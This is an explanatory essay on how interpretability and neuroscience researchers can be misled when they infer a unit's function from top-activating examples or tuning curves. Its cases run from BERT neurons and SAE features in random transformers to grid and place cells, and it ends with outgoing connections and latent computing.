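Top-activating examples can show only one of these features. Suppose a unit has an activity of about 10 on legal citations, about 4 on dates, and almost none on anything else. In a million passages, 1,000 contain a citation and 50,000 contain a date. The twenty strongest examples will all be citations, so a reader would label the unit "legal citations", even though citations make up only 2% of the passages that activate it. In a collection with no legal documents, the same method would produce the label "dates".

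Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. They took 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final-layer activity at a marker that BERT places at the beginning. Researchers often use this activity as a summary of the sentence.

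In the Quora collection, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each collection by itself suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the meanings differed.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. But both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions in BERT's activity, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences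 is no evidence that the neuron is a special direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activity space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each collection. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten are often neighbours and share a topic, even if the topic has nothing to do with the direction. Finally, people readily see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators found far more patterns than others.

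A few unusual sentences can also dominate the lists of top examples. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top examples for 56 neurons. How high an activation must be to count as "top" depends on the collection. When the researchers compared a neuron's ten highest activations in one collection with its ten highest in another, the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time.

Some directions in BERT do have a consistent relationship to certain words. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common as activity rose. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of pairs of neurons and words in a single collection of sentences, and for almost none in all four collections. It happened for 23 to 30% of pairs in a single collection and for 1.9% in all four, so most of the relationships found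 in one collection don't hold in all four.

### Testing written descriptions of units

Language models can now write descriptions of units in bulk. A description can fail by predicting activity that doesn't occur or by missing activity that does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested for both failures in descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The descriptions came from a project that covered 300,000 neurons.

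The project had scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity from it, then correlating the predictions with the real activity. Huang and colleagues chose 300 descriptions at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all descriptions. They looked for false predictions by having another model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them, to find activity it had missed.

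The neurons were active on only 64% of the words that the descriptions said should activate them (the precision), and the descriptions covered only 50% of the words that did activate them (the recall). For example, a neuron described as responding to four-digit years was active on 1959 but not on 2003. Among these 300 descriptions, those that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

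The scores were misleading because of how the project chose its test passages. Each score used ten passages, five from among the neuron's strongest and five at random. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The error will show up only if one of the five random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is

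1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

so the description will nearly always get a perfect score, even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

The test by Huang and colleagues was strict in counting any activity above zero, so a description of a neuron's strong responses scored lower for missing very weak ones, which may not matter to the network. Both models are also old now. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes in describing the same passages, but no model can describe activity it has not been shown. Other methods base descriptions partly on a unit's effect on the network's output.

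### Brette's objection to tuning curves

Romain Brette, who studies hearing, makes a more general criticism in the blog post *Some propositions for future spatial hearing research (II)*. A tuning curve shows how one neuron responds to many stimuli, but the brain only ever receives the responses of all its neurons to one stimulus. Here are the responses of two invented neurons to sounds from different directions, in spikes per second.

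| | Sound from 0° | Sound from 30° |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 50 | 30 |
| Neuron B | 5 | 20 |

An experimenter reads along the rows and concludes that A prefers 0° and B prefers 30°, but the brain has only one column at a time. When a sound comes from 30°, A is more active than B, so a listener that relied on the most active neuron's preferred direction would wrongly place the sound at 0°. Relying on the most active neuron works only if the neurons' tuning curves have the same height and shape, or at least if these don't vary systematically with the preferred direction. According to Brette, nobody had properly checked this for the neurons that help to locate sounds. Each auditory nerve fibre is tuned to a frequency, but the most active fibre doesn't reliably indicate which frequency is playing.

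Brette also argues that a true representation of location must stay the same for all sounds that seem to come from the same place, and that single neurons don't have this property. An experimenter who varies only the direction of one sound can work out the direction from a neuron's firing rate. The rest of the brain has no information that loudness and pitch are being held constant, so a tuning curve measured this way is weak evidence that the neuron's firing rate encodes direction.

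The best reply is that the brain could use a less simple rule, such as comparing the rates of two neurons. A fires 10 times as much as B for a sound from 0° and 1.5 times as much for one from 30°, so the ratio of their rates gives the direction, even if a louder sound doubles both rates. With more neurons, later stages can allow for more properties, and a population whose tuning depends on both hue and texture can convey both. Complete tuning curves, including their heights and widths, are also what a researcher needs to predict the columns from the rows.

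This reply successfully defends codes that use many neurons, but it does little to support the claim that a single neuron codes for a feature. It also requires tuning curves from all the contexts that matter, which researchers seldom have. Brette accepts that the problem would disappear if the shapes of the curves were unrelated to their preferred values, and otherwise recommends recording as much of the population as possible.

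### Controls

The simplest control is to measure the same unit with several sets of stimuli that differ in more than the tested feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend this for language models, where it is easy to do. The sets should come from different kinds of source, because using two samples of Quora questions would probably have led to the same wrong label for neuron 221.

A large random sample can put an upper limit on how much the researcher has missed. If a unit responds to none of n randomly chosen inputs outside its description, the researcher can be 95% confident that it responds to no more than about 3/n of such inputs. With 300 inputs the limit is 1%, so in a person who knows 20,000 things, the unit could still respond to as many as 200 of them. Lowering the limit to two things would take about 30,000 pictures, which is impractical with a patient but easy with an artificial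 network.

To test a label based on top examples, the sample should cover the unit's whole range of activity. A researcher can divide the range into bands, draw the same number of passages at random from each, and check how many fit the label. In the invented example, "legal citations" would fit all the passages with activity near 10 and almost none with activity near 4. After weighting each band by how often it occurs, the researcher would find that the label covers about 2% of the unit's active passages. The sample should also include passages with no activity, since some of them may fit the label.

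Researchers can also search for stimuli that contradict the description. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm called XDream, in which an image-generating network that isn't limited to realistic objects evolves pictures to activate a neuron more and more strongly. They evolved pictures that strongly activated face neurons and had people assess them, to find out whether the neurons are selective for faces as such or for visual features that other things can share. This kind of search is good at finding stimuli that activate a unit but don't fit its description. Researchers have to look separately for stimuli that clearly fit the description but leave the unit inactive.

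Tests on natural inputs show whether a description holds under the conditions in which the unit normally works. Earlier experiments presented faces and bodies separately and found that face cells didn't respond to bodies. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports recordings from two monkeys looking at complex natural scenes. The face cells also responded to places where a face ought to be, such as above a body, even when something else was there. Natural scenes bring back the problem of correlated variables, so they work best alongside controlled stimuli. Benjamin also suggests training a flexible machine-learning model to predict the unit's activity and using its accuracy as a benchmark. If a simple tuning curve predicts the responses to natural inputs much less well than the flexible model does, the unit's activity depends on something the curve leaves out.

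## Tuning in untrained networks and in networks trained for another task

A unit can have reliable tuning, free of noise and confounds, without being specialized for the feature. If its inputs vary smoothly with the feature, almost any set of weights will give it a smooth tuning curve. Researchers can check for this by looking for the same tuning in an untrained network, whose weights are random, or in a network trained for a different task. If the tuning there is just as good, the curve is no evidence that learning or evolution shaped the unit to handle that feature.

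### How random weights produce tidy curves

Imagine a layer of input channels that respond to the direction of a moving object. Their preferred directions φ_j are evenly spaced around the circle, and channel j responds to direction θ with strength

exp(cos(θ − φ_j) − 1)

This is 1 at the preferred direction, falls to half at 72° on either side, and is 0.14 in the opposite direction. A unit in the next layer adds up the channels using weights w_j, which are random numbers with a mean of zero:

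h(θ) = Σ w_j exp(cos(θ − φ_j) − 1)

To find the shape of h, we can break each channel's curve into cosines with one, two, three or more peaks per turn. The first three amplitudes are proportional to the Bessel coefficients I₁(1), I₂(1) and I₃(1), which are 0.565, 0.136 and 0.022. The channels' curves are rotated copies of one another, so their weighted sum contains the same cosines, each multiplied by a random factor. These factors have the same average size for every cosine, so the variance each cosine contributes depends on its squared coefficient.

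| Peaks per turn | Squared coefficient | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.319 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 0.018 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |

About 94% of the variation in the summed input is a cosine with one peak, the textbook shape of a direction-tuned neuron. The share differs between units because the weights are random. If there are many channels, about four in five units have more than 80% of their variance in the one-peaked cosine, and in about one in twenty the two-peaked cosine is larger. The preferred directions of these units cover the circle evenly, so an experimenter recording from them would seem to have found a well-organised code for direction.

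The result depends on the channels being broad. I also tried narrower channels, with response exp(10(cos(θ − φ_j) − 1)), which falls to half its maximum about 21° from φ_j. With these, the single cosine accounts for only 40% of the variance, and many units have irregular curves with several peaks.

Motor cortex may be a real example. Lalazar, Abbott and Vaadia (2016), in *Tuning Curves for Arm Posture Control in Motor Cortex Are Consistent with Random Connectivity*, recorded from monkeys holding their hands at different points in three-dimensional space. Each neuron's firing had a strong linear component, which rose steadily as the hand's position shifted in one direction, and an irregular component that varied over short distances. The linear component corresponds to the cosine tuning that researchers had long reported in motor cortex. A model with entirely random connections from smoothly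 tuned inputs reproduced the average size of both components and how much they varied between neurons.

This makes cosine tuning poor evidence for orderly wiring, but it doesn't prove that the connections are random, since an orderly network could produce the same mixture of curves. Both the regular and irregular components helped to predict the activity of the arm muscles, so the irregular component wasn't just noise. An experimenter who kept only the regular part of each curve would discard information that the muscles might depend on.

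Random networks can contain units that prefer whole categories of object, as well as the number-tuned units described earlier. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found face-selective units in image networks with random weights. These units shared many properties with face cells in monkeys, and the researchers suggested that random connections could give a young brain a head start in detecting faces. They also found units selective for various other objects, so the random networks were not specialized for faces.

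Some selectivity for categories is almost unavoidable. Suppose a unit adds up the pixels of an image with random weights, and the squared distance between the average face and the average house is a tenth of the total variance within each category. If that variance is spread over many independent dimensions, the unit's preference for faces over houses, measured in standard deviations of its response within a category, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.32, across such units. These preferences are weak, but with 200 images of each category, about 16% of the units will prefer faces at p < 0.001 and about as many will prefer houses.

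### Place cells in networks that recognise objects

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) asked whether the brain's best-known navigation cells could be by-products of this kind. They built a virtual laboratory where a simulated animal explored a square area with 289 positions in a 17-by-17 grid. At each position the animal took 24 pictures, turning 15° between them, for a total of 6,936.

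Luo and colleagues ran the pictures through several image networks, including VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a network that compares patches of an image with one another). They tested each network both with random weights and with weights trained to recognise objects in photographs. No network received information about the animal's movements or was trained to work out where a picture was taken.

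The researchers then fitted linear decoders that used a layer's activity to estimate the animal's position, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. They fitted the decoders on pictures from some positions and tested them on others. Even when fitted on only 30% of the positions, the decoders did much better than guessing at random or always naming the centre of the room. This was true even in the untrained networks, though the untrained VGG-16 gave less accurate estimates than the trained one. Pictures from neighbouring positions look alike, so a network's activity tends to change gradually as the animal moves, even if its weights are random.

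Next, Luo and colleagues classified every unit by criteria that other researchers had used for neurons or for artificial navigation networks.

| Type of unit | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Place | The unit has at least one area of high activity that covers 10 or more pixels of its activity map but no more than half the environment |
| Head-direction | The average of 24 arrows, one for each direction and as long as the unit's mean activity in that direction, is long |
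| Border | Activity within three bins of one wall is so much higher than activity in the middle that the unit's border score exceeds 0.5 |

Many units in the object-recognition networks met these criteria, and so did many in the untrained versions. Most of the tuned units had more than one type of tuning, often both place and head-direction tuning. Layers with more "spatial" units didn't consistently give better estimates of position.

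To test whether the tuned units mattered, Luo and colleagues ranked them by how well they met each criterion, removed the highest-ranked ones and fitted new decoders to the rest. Even when they removed a large share of these units, the estimates hardly got worse, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoders worsened the estimates more, but the remaining units still carried usable information. They concluded that spatial cell types are inevitable in complex networks and superfluous to spatial cognition.

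The second half of that conclusion goes too far, because fitting new decoders tests only whether other units carry the same information. Suppose that each of 1,000 units carries the animal's distance from a wall plus independent noise as large as the width of the room. One unit is useless by itself, but the average of all 1,000 is accurate to about 3% of the room's width. Removing any 500 units and averaging the rest raises the error only to about 4.5%. But if the original decoder still divided the summed activity by 1,000, it would give about half the true distance. The original decoder therefore relied on the missing units, even though the code is redundant.

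An object-recognition network also has no output for location, so the experiment can't show whether the network itself uses its place units for navigation. To test whether the units are used, the researchers could have left the decoders unchanged or checked whether removing the units made the network worse at recognising objects, though the second test would concern a use unrelated to space.

The journal eLife, which published the paper with its reviews, judged the findings important but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer suspected that the virtual room made the task easy, because its walls had strong oriented features that differed between views. Another pointed out that linear decoding from many weakly tuned units isn't a demanding test of spatial information, and that a claim about spatial cognition would need a network that navigates.

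Several objections concerned differences between the artificial units and real cells:

- Real place and head-direction cells keep their tuning in the dark, but the pictures that drive the artificial units would disappear.
- When a prominent landmark moves, the preferred directions of real head-direction cells rotate together, including those of cells that prefer to face away from it. Independent responses to visual features wouldn't do this.
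- The example head-direction units in the networks were also strongly affected by position, whereas most real head-direction cells are only weakly affected by it.
- Most of the tuned units depended on head direction, and only a small minority were place units without this dependence. Many real place cells fire in the same place whichever way the animal faces.
- The networks weren't shown to have grid cells, whose regular firing patterns are harder to explain as a simple visual response.

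In the response that accompanies *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, the researchers explained that they meant the networks as a null hypothesis, which anyone claiming to have found a new spatial cell type should first rule out, and not as a model of the brain. They planned further experiments with blurred pictures and different rooms.

That is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but it doesn't support the paper's recommendation to abandon cell types. As the third reviewer argued, showing that a null hypothesis exists isn't enough. Researchers also have to show that real cells fit it as well as they fit the alternative. The behaviour of head-direction cells around a moving landmark suggests that some don't. The experiment does show that meeting the usual criteria for a place or border cell is weak evidence of a role in navigation.

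### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular lattice. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and each animal has a handful of modules with different spacings. The leading theory is that grid cells support path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its movements.

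In 2018 Cueva and Wei, and separately Banino and colleagues, trained artificial networks to perform path integration and reported units with grid-like tuning. It would be good evidence for what grid cells are for if grids appeared whenever a network learned this task. But smoothed random noise can also look grid-like, because the usual grid score measures how well a firing pattern matches itself after a 60° turn, and a map of random blobs will sometimes score well by chance. Sorscher and colleagues later found that the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network were indistinguishable from such noise.

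Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, offered a mathematical account of when true lattices should appear. In their networks, the input was the animal's velocity and the output had to match the activity of simulated place cells. The researchers chose the shape of these targets, giving each place cell a central bump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition. Along one dimension, the target is the difference of two bell curves:

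f(x) = α_E exp(−x²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−x²/2σ_I²)

One can break this shape down into waves. The strongest wave has a wavelength of 2π/k*, where

k*² = 2 / (σ_I² − σ_E²) × ln(α_I σ_I³ / α_E σ_E³)

With a bump of width 1 and height 1, and a ring of width 2 and height ½, the strongest wave repeats every 6.5 units. Doubling both widths doubles this distance. Without the inhibitory ring, the strongest component is flat and has no wavelength. A network that has to reproduce these targets efficiently will develop units that follow the strongest waves. Preventing the units from having negative activity favours combinations of three waves at 60° to one another, which form a triangular lattice.

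Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often grids appear without such carefully chosen targets. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, the training method and the form of the output. Most networks learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimetres. Few developed grid-like units, even though one unit with a high grid score was enough for a network to count as a possible success.

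Grids did not appear when the output was a pair of coordinates, or when the simulated place cells were simple bumps. They appeared reliably only with a particular version of the bump-and-ring shape, which real place cells don't have. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells several fields of different sizes, as many real place cells have, the networks located the animal just as well but had no grids. The grid spacing also depended on the width the researchers chose for the targets, and almost every network had only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had in effect built the grids into the targets.

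Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results matched their theory's predictions, since hexagonal grids emerged robustly under the conditions the theory specifies and were absent elsewhere. Their fuller account, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, also stresses that the units' activity must not be negative.

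In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that this defence supported their main point. The theory concerns waves in the targets and would work just as well without path integration. Sorscher's group had also found grids in simple networks that received no velocity signal and only had to reproduce the targets. Sorscher and colleagues also reported that grids survived changes in the width of the targets, but they varied it only from 11 to 13 centimetres. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied it from 8 to 20 centimetres, grids often disappeared.

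New code from Sorscher's group produced square lattices from simple bumps without a ring. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this depended on a different architecture and on a 50% rate of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. With less dropout, the lattices disappeared but the networks path-integrated just as well. So the grids in these networks resulted from choices that did not affect how well the networks performed the task.

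The dispute has since shifted from whether these choices matter toward which are plausible in a brain. In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) agree that the lack of inhibitory rings around real place fields is a serious problem for the original theory. They are less concerned about the models' sensitivity to their settings, since the brain could use the right ones. They also argue that path integration, unlike the targets, aligns the hexagonal lattices. Models that only have to represent position efficiently can produce these lattices, but in two groups rotated by 30° relative to each other, which isn't seen in animals.

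A module with aligned lattices makes path integration easy. If one of its cells is active and the animal takes a step north, the cell whose lattice is shifted one step north should become active next, wherever the animal is. The shared lattice is a drawback for a code that only has to represent position, because places one lattice period apart produce the same activity in every cell of the module. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks develop realistic grids when they must path-integrate, represent position precisely and keep their activity low and non-negative. Producing several modules also requires a training objective that rewards the network for separating the representations of positions that would otherwise look alike, but not for pushing well-separated representations further apart. Schaeffer's group later used such an objective to train networks with several modules.

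These models still don't show that grid units perform the task. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies of standard recurrent networks in which units with striped firing patterns seemed to perform path integration, and the networks could still perform it without their grid units. In mice, by contrast, removing a type of receptor from the region disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and impaired path integration. The case for the function of real grid cells therefore rests on evidence like this rather than on their resemblance to artificial units.

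Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like units in networks trained for tasks unrelated to space, and took this to suggest that grids are a generally effective code. The finding also weakens the argument that a network with grids must be doing path integration.

In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 2,048 units without place-cell targets. The network learned to predict what an animal would sense next from partly hidden sensations and signals about the animal's movement. By their criteria, 58 units were grid-like and 307 were place-like. Across ten networks with different random starting weights, the number of place-like units was stable at about 299, but the number of grid-like units averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19.

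The number of grid-like units also depended heavily on the grid score required and on a biological constraint in the network. Lowering the required score from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the number from 58 to 542. With the required score at 0.3, removing the constraint that each neuron must either excite or inhibit all the neurons it connects to reduced the number from 58 to 3. Wang and colleagues respond well to the objection that researchers built grids into the training targets, but they don't show that predicting sensations generally produces grids.

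### Features of language models with random weights

The same question arises for sparse autoencoder features, which researchers usually judge by whether a language model can describe them well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good descriptions are evidence that a model has learned something. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each.

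| Version | Weights and inputs |
|---|---|
| Trained | The finished model |
| Starting point | The model's weights before any training |
| Randomised | Random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Randomised, with trained embeddings | As above, except that the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output are the trained ones |
| Noise control | The trained model, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs |

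For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 features and had a language model describe each one from passages that activated it. To score a description, they marked some tokens in other passages and asked the language model which marks matched the feature. The score was the probability that the model would rank a correct mark above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed with model size. Standard measures of how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity also did not clearly distinguish the trained versions from the randomised ones.

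The main reason seems to be that a random network still receives meaningful text. If the word "bridge" always enters the network as the same vector, its effects will be recognisable several layers later, even with random weights. An autoencoder can then find a feature that is active on "bridge", and a description of that feature will be easy to write and almost perfectly accurate. The noise control removes this consistency, which explains why its features were so hard to describe.

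Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this argument. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and D contains their directions. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are still active, but their directions are now those in WD. An autoencoder could therefore recover them even if the network had learned nothing. In further simulations, random networks with nonlinear units seemed to preserve the structure of the input and also make their activity sparser. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

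The features were not equally complex, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features become more abstract. In the randomised models, it stayed low, because most features responded to one or a few particular tokens. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, however, since it was also high in the noise control, where features had no consistent relationship to tokens.

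*SAEBench* (2025) confirmed that description scores are a poor way to tell trained and random models apart. In a comparison using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the trained version's description score was only slightly higher. The trained version did much better on most tests that used known concepts, such as predicting whether a concept is present from a small number of features. The random model scored higher on one test, which checks whether changing selected features affects one concept without affecting others. That result may be misleading, because classifiers trained on a random model's activity are usually less accurate to begin with, which makes the two scores hard to compare.

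Earlier studies had found clearer differences in other settings. Description scores distinguished trained one-layer language models from random ones, and autoencoders extracted much more useful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because an important concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't have to be rare in the input or correspond to a single token. Their result is therefore a reason to distrust average description scores, but it doesn't imply that autoencoder features from trained language models are meaningless.

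### What an untrained baseline rules out

What a baseline can rule out depends on which properties of the original network it keeps.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What stronger tuning in the network of interest suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed random maps | The smoothness of the tuning | The pattern is more than a chance arrangement of smooth blobs |
| Random starting weights | The architecture and inputs | Training strengthened the tuning |
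| Random weights with trained statistics | The architecture, inputs and typical size of the weights | The arrangement of the trained weights matters |
| A network trained for another task | The architecture and the general effects of training | The particular task matters |

If a baseline has as many tuned units as the network of interest, their number is not evidence that training produced them. Training may still have changed individual units, as it did in the network that Mistry and colleagues taught to count dots. Two networks with similar numbers of tuned units can also differ in how sharply the units respond, how stable they are in new conditions, or how accurate they are as a group. Researchers should therefore compare the whole distribution of tuning strengths on the same inputs. They should also test several sets of random weights, because a single random network may be unusual.

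The comparison is harder for a brain, which has no untrained copy with random connections. Experimenters have to use a model of one instead, and the result depends on whether the model's inputs are realistic. In the direction example, random weights are a good explanation for cosine tuning only if the input channels are broad. Experimenters can measure how broad the real inputs are.

Even if random weights fully explain a unit's tuning, later stages may still use it. Consider a network whose first layer consists of the random direction-tuned units described above. During training, the first layer's weights never change, and the network learns only how strongly each unit should affect the output:

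y(θ) = Σ v_i h_i(θ)

With enough units, the network can learn weights v_i that make the output follow almost any smooth function of direction, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Every unit has the same tuning curve before and after training, so comparing tuning curves would show no difference between the trained and untrained networks. But the trained network uses these units to steer, and each unit's contribution depends on its outgoing weight v_i as well as its tuning. Two units with identical tuning curves could even turn the wheel in opposite directions.

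## What the unit's outgoing connections add

A tuning curve describes what makes a unit active, but not where the unit's output goes or what effect it has there. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, suggested calling the pattern of a unit's outgoing connections its "projective field", by analogy with the receptive field. The idea came from a small artificial network whose units looked like edge detectors but had a different function.

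### A network that computes shape from shading

After Hubel and Wiesel found V1 cells that prefer bars and edges, most researchers assumed that these cells detect the boundaries of objects. Sejnowski and Lehky noted that boundaries take up little of a typical image, yet most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges. These cells also respond, more weakly, to gradual changes in brightness, such as the shading on a ball. Sejnowski and Lehky asked whether these weaker responses could help the brain work out the shape of a surface.

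At any point on a curved surface, the curvature is greatest in one direction and smallest in the direction at right angles to it. These two values are the principal curvatures. On the side of a cylinder, for example, one of them is zero. The network had to estimate both curvatures and the direction of the larger one from a small patch of an image, even when the light came from a different angle or the surface moved slightly within the patch. It had three layers:

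1. The input layer had 122 units in two overlapping grids of 61. Each unit compared the brightness at one point with the brightness around it, as cells in the retina do. Units in one grid preferred a bright centre and units in the other a dark one.
2. The middle layer had 27 "hidden" units, which received signals from the input layer and sent signals to the output layer. All their connections started with small random weights.
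3. The output layer had 24 units in four rows of six. The six units in a row preferred different directions of curvature. Two rows were for the smaller principal curvature and two for the larger, with one row in each pair for convex surfaces and one for concave.

Sejnowski and Lehky trained the network on 2,000 computer-generated images of matte, curved surfaces. They left out sharp boundaries so that shading was the only cue to shape. After each image, a learning algorithm slightly adjusted the weights to bring the output closer to the correct answer. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and the network also did well on new images.

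Most of the hidden units developed receptive fields with elongated regions of excitation and inhibition, much like those of simple cells in V1. An experimenter who tested them with bars would probably have called them bar or edge detectors, although the network had never received an image with an edge. Their roles became clear only from their connections to the output layer. Some units mainly affected outputs for particular directions of curvature. Others excited the outputs for convex surfaces and inhibited those for concave ones, or the reverse, largely regardless of direction. A few, with round receptive fields, distinguished the larger curvature from the smaller and seemed to carry information about their ratio.

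The output units are an even clearer example, because Sejnowski and Lehky had decided in advance that they would represent curvature. When tested with bars, these units were tuned to orientation and responded less if the bar was too long, as some complex cells in V1 do. Someone with only these measurements would have had no reason to think the units represented curvature.

Training runs with other random starting weights produced the same three types of hidden unit. About 20 hidden units were enough for the best performance. The rest developed no clear pattern of connections, and removing them made no difference.

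The network does not show that V1 cells compute curvature. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) concluded only that it is hard to deduce a neuron's function from its receptive field alone. Projective fields were also unusually easy to interpret in this network, because the researchers knew what every output unit stood for. In the cortex, the roles of the cells that receive a neuron's signals are usually uncertain too, so researchers who find those cells still have to work out what they do.

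### Identical tuning, different roles

A network of three units is enough to show how tuning and role can separate. Each unit receives the same number s, multiplies it by an input weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if not. The input weights are 1, 1 and −1, so the activities are

h₁ = max(0, s), h₂ = max(0, s), h₃ = max(0, −s)

The output weights are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which makes the network's output

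y = 0.5h₁ + 0h₂ − 0.5h₃ = s/2

Units 1 and 2 have the same tuning curve. At s = 2, both have an activity of 2 and the output is 1. Removing unit 1 reduces the output to 0, but removing unit 2 leaves it at 1. As in the steering-wheel example, this difference comes from the output weights, which tuning curves don't include.

Measuring the output of the whole network wouldn't settle the matter either. Other output weights give the same output at every value of s, with the same three tuning curves:

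| Output weights | Output at s = 2 | Without unit 1 | Without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In these three networks, unit 2 has no effect on the output, helps unit 1 produce it, or partly cancels unit 1's effect. An experimenter who recorded every unit and the output for every possible input could not tell the networks apart without looking at the connections or interfering with a unit.

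### Tuned neurons that contribute nothing

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, describe the same separation in recurrent networks, whose neurons send signals back to one another. Many neurons in such a network can jointly hold a small number of variables. In the simplest case there is one variable, κ, which is a weighted sum of the activities of N neurons:

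κ = (1/N) Σ n_i r_i

When the network has settled and receives no input, each neuron's activity is

r_i = tanh(m_i κ)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The weight m_i determines the neuron's tuning curve for κ, while n_i determines how much the neuron contributes to κ. A neuron with a large m_i and an n_i of zero is strongly tuned to the variable but has no effect on it.

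A small memory network shows what follows from this. Over time, κ changes according to

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ n_i tanh(m_i κ)

where τ sets the speed. When κ is close to zero, the right-hand side is approximately (g − 1)κ, with g = (1/N) Σ n_i m_i. If g is above 1, κ moves away from zero and settles at either a positive or a negative value, so the network can store one bit. If g is below 1, κ fades to zero and the network forgets. Here is an invented network of four neurons, with two possible changes to their tuning.

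| Neuron | n | Original m | m after change A | m after change B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| g | | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

Change A alters all four tuning curves and reverses the preference of neuron 3, but the memory survives, with its two stable values moving only from about ±0.96 to ±0.83. Change B leaves neurons 3 and 4 unchanged but destroys the memory. Neurons 3 and 4 are tuned to the stored bit in the original network, but they contribute nothing to storing it.

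Dinc and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network that stored two bits and therefore had four stable states. They made large random changes to the tuning weights in directions that leave sums like g unchanged. Many neurons' tuning changed substantially, but the network kept all four states. Changes about an eighth as large, in directions that affect those sums, altered individual neurons' tuning less but eliminated all four states. This could help explain how animals' behaviour stays stable while their neurons' tuning gradually changes over days or weeks.

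In another simulation, they added 100 neurons that were tuned to the stored bits but had contribution weights of zero. They then added strong random connections among all the neurons, so the new neurons did influence the original ones. Disturbing the original neurons changed the stored bits, as expected, but disturbing the added neurons did not, and the network soon returned to its previous state when the disturbance ended.

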